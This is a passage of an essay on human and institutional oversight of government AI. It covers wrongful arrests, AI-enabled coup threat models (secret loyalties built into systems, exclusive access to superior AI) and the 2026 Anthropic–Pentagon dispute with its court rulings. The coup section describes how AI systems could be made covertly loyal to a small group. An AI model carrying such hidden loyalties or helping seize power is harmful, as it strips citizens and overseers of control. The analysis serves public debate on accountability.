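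Green finds the same pattern in the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The police chief and all three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the police investigation. The chief said on television that face recognition had not failed, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it despite opposition in the city. Green also describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits.

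It was fair to blame the detective, since a more careful investigation would have cleared Williams. But disciplining two officers left the department's rules as they were. Williams's lawsuit changed them, just as it took a Royal Commission to establish what senior officials had known about Robodebt. In both cases, people outside the agency restored accountability years after the harm. If an agency recorded who chose the data, the threshold and the caseload, and had a senior official sign for those choices as Jonas signs for each letter, a member of parliament would know whom to question.

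### Who could refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the leader can fall. In August 1991, for example, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

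If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The researchers recommend designing systems to refuse to help with a coup, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and preventing any one person from controlling the most capable ones.

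Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar conclusion in the constitution it published for them in January 2026. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic makes the request. But the constitution covers the company's general-access models, so it doesn't settle what a version built for the armed forces would do.

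People can check a government by refusing unlawful orders, but keeping a human in the loop preserves little of this check if the number of people involved falls. Suppose a government needs 1,000 officers to make unlawful arrests, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. If machines make the arrests and only ten people approve them, that chance falls to about 10 percent. The government could also choose those ten for their loyalty.

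One person's refusal rarely stops an order from being carried out, however, and officials often comply. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that received orders to murder Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. The commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the almost 500 men accepted at first. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

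Refusal therefore works mainly when many people refuse or when those who do are hard to replace, like the Alpha unit. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" is easy to replace. The reviewer may also not realise there is anything to refuse, because someone who sees only one name and one score on a screen can't tell that everyone on the list is an opponent of the government.

People who can refuse orders can also obstruct democracy. In March 1914, dozens of British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would accept dismissal rather than impose self-government for Ireland on Ulster, where many Protestants opposed it. The elected House of Commons had backed the policy, but the war minister assured the officers in writing that the army would not crush political opposition to it. The government later disowned that assurance. The officers were unelected, and voters who had supported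 the policy had no way to overrule them.

The usual answer depends on whether the order or policy is lawful. A soldier must refuse a clearly unlawful order, while an official who dislikes a lawful policy may object or resign but should not sabotage it. A developer could apply the same distinction to an AI system. It helps least when the law barely covers the act, or when the person giving the order can change the rules.

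### Letting the public choose the system

Even perfect human review doesn't address the objection that the state shouldn't use a system at all. Green points out that critics of police face recognition would object to an accurate system as well, some even more strongly, because it would make surveillance more effective. A good reviewer would then make it harder to argue against the system. Green therefore proposes institutional oversight, in which public bodies control whether and how an agency uses a system.

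The requirement has two stages. First, the agency must justify the system in writing and show with evidence that any human review it plans would work. Second, it must publish this justification, and may not use the system until the public has reviewed it and a participatory process has approved it. The burden of proof is on the agency, and the requirement applies only to decisions whose stakes are above some threshold.

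Green would rule out some uses entirely. For the rest, Green would require the agency to consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by open and rigorous tests that match the stakes. The table shows what follows from these two judgments.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Rely mainly on the algorithm, with people supervising | People decide, unless tests show that the algorithm helps them |
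| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, unless tests show that the algorithm helps them | People decide without it |

Finding out whether Ana earned wages in June requires little discretion, but her agency's model is untrustworthy because its data can't show whether she did. The agency would have to let officials decide without the model unless it had evidence that they decide better with it. It could test this in a trial with planted errors. If reviewers missed 45 of 50 false alerts caused by back pay, the agency would have to publish that figure before sending the first real letter.

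Approval takes time, which delays the benefits of a useful system. Oakland, California, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018. City departments must describe the expected effects and propose rules for use, an advisory commission reviews them, and the elected council decides. This is practical for cameras that police will use for years, but less so for a model that its developer updates every month. An agency would need approval for a range of permitted changes and a rule for when a change is large enough to require a new vote.

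The public can also choose badly, as Flint's residents did when they pressed the city to drop its pipe-finding algorithm. Few citizens can assess a model's test results, and the people with most at stake, such as benefit claimants, may be the least likely to attend a hearing. But some questions, such as whether to set a threshold at 80 or 90, are political rather than technical, and the fraud manager at Ana's agency decided that one alone.

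In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux proposes designing human oversight as democracies design their institutions, on the assumption that the people in them may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux derives six principles: overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and others, and work openly. In a welfare office, reviewers could rotate, give reasons and publish their error rates. The same principles could apply to the body that approves the system. If approval expired after two years, the agency would have to return with evidence of how the system had performed.

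### When the system is secret

The public can approve a system only if it knows the system exists. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks, a former White House national security lawyer, describes how secrecy hides security agencies' actions from voters and most legislators, while the complexity of AI can keep the agencies themselves from knowing why a system produced its result. Even a legislator who gets past the secrecy may therefore find that officials can't explain the system.

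Security agencies usually rely on substitutes for public scrutiny, such as legislators on intelligence committees, inspectors general and the agencies' own lawyers. In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks added technology companies, allied governments, and states and cities, which may learn about secret activities and have their own reasons to object. These substitutes can ask questions that the public can't, but they may lack the power to compel an answer, and voters can't easily judge how well they do the job.

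After the strike on the school in Minab, members of Congress asked the right questions about human review, but by early December, more than nine months later, the Pentagon did not appear to have published its findings. Some members may have learned more in classified briefings, but voters can't use information from those briefings to hold anyone to account.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how officers choose targets would help an enemy, but not everything needs to be secret. The year after a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado, Britain's defence ministry published its inquiry, including what the battery's crew saw and how long they had to decide. Congress and the public have so far been unable to check in similar detail what the reviewers did at Minab.

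### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to a secret programme may be one of the few outsiders able to object to it. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether such a company may also set conditions.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

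In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

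Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

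The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about more than their contract. Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that attack with a human out of the loop, so the term "any lawful use" would let the Pentagon use Claude in such weapons whenever Pentagon policy allowed. Anthropic's terms would have set a stricter rule, but only for Claude.

### Each side's case

The Pentagon argues that command of the armed forces belongs to an elected president, not to a software company. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. If every supplier set its own limits, commanders in the middle of an operation would have to know which contract covered which model.

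The government also made a practical argument about reliability. According to the legal publication Lawfare, it feared that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. A Pentagon memorandum cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record linked the episode to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier makes operations uncertain when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

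Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that a manufacturer may decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe, especially when it knows how the product fails. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and couldn't access the model once it was running on the government's systems. By the August ruling, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had such access.

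This lack of access weakens the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a mission. It also weakens the idea of the company as a democratic safeguard, because a supplier that can't see how its customer uses a model can't report a breach. Anthropic answers to its owners and managers, not to voters. A company with looser principles could use the same freedom to set conditions that serve only itself.

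### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, in two courts. In March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, as a result, in May Anthropic could not take on new defence contracts but could keep working with other agencies. At the hearing that month, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

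On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair procedure, and had no basis for treating it as a saboteur. The Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and told it the two sides were "very close". But Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier.

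The appeals court ruled the opposite way by two votes to one on 25 September, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

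Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk becoming a national security threat. CCIA, a computer industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

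The majority's point about new versions is valid, but it applies to every company that trains its own models. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Anthropic differed from other companies because it refused the clause, and a company can do that without being likely to sabotage anything.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since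 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts. Lin's judgment has already set aside the other designation.

### The contract-termination clause

While the courts were still considering the case, President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, directs security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor.

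Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. Breaking Defense reads the clause as aimed at Anthropic, although the National Security Agency was using the company's Claude Mythos model and could continue under an exception. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, and it is unclear whether a restriction that exists only on paper lets a company "prevent use". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects agencies to translate the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, which could settle the question.

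There is a good case for part of this, because an army should not depend on a weapon that its manufacturer can disable in wartime, and a supplier with that ability would have more power over the use of force than most elected politicians. But a clause that also covers open refusals would remove one of the few outside checks on secret programmes, and the memorandum puts little in its place. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and bans unlawful surveillance, but agencies report exceptions to two presidential advisers, with no mention of Congress, and a classified annex deals with sensitive issues. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy as lip service.

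### Who should set the requirement?

The two courts ruled on free speech, fair procedure and procurement law, not on how much human judgment a lethal AI system needs. However Anthropic's cases end on appeal, the Pentagon could still build an autonomous weapon with another company's model, or choose to keep a human in the loop. Courts could enforce a standard that Congress had written, but they have little basis for inventing one.

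The executive has the expertise and can adapt its rules quickly, but those rules are supposed to restrain the executive itself, which can change them without a vote. A company can resist pressure from the executive, as Anthropic did, but its terms bind only its own customers. They no longer restrain the executive once a rival accepts the work.

Congress is better placed to set the rules than either the Pentagon or its contractors. A statute would apply to every supplier and every president until Congress changed it, and members would have to defend their votes in public. It would also answer part of each side's complaint. The Pentagon would no longer face private rules written by its contractors, and companies could more easily accept "any lawful use" if the law itself limited autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Legislators may also lack expertise and could write a rule that is out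 of date within a year, but they could set the principle and let the Pentagon fill in technical details that Congress reviews regularly.

Even a well-written statute would depend on information that Congress couldn't obtain, or at least couldn't publish, after Minab. The statute would need to require the Pentagon to record what reviewers saw, how long they had and what they rejected, and to give those records to the committees within a fixed time after a strike goes wrong.
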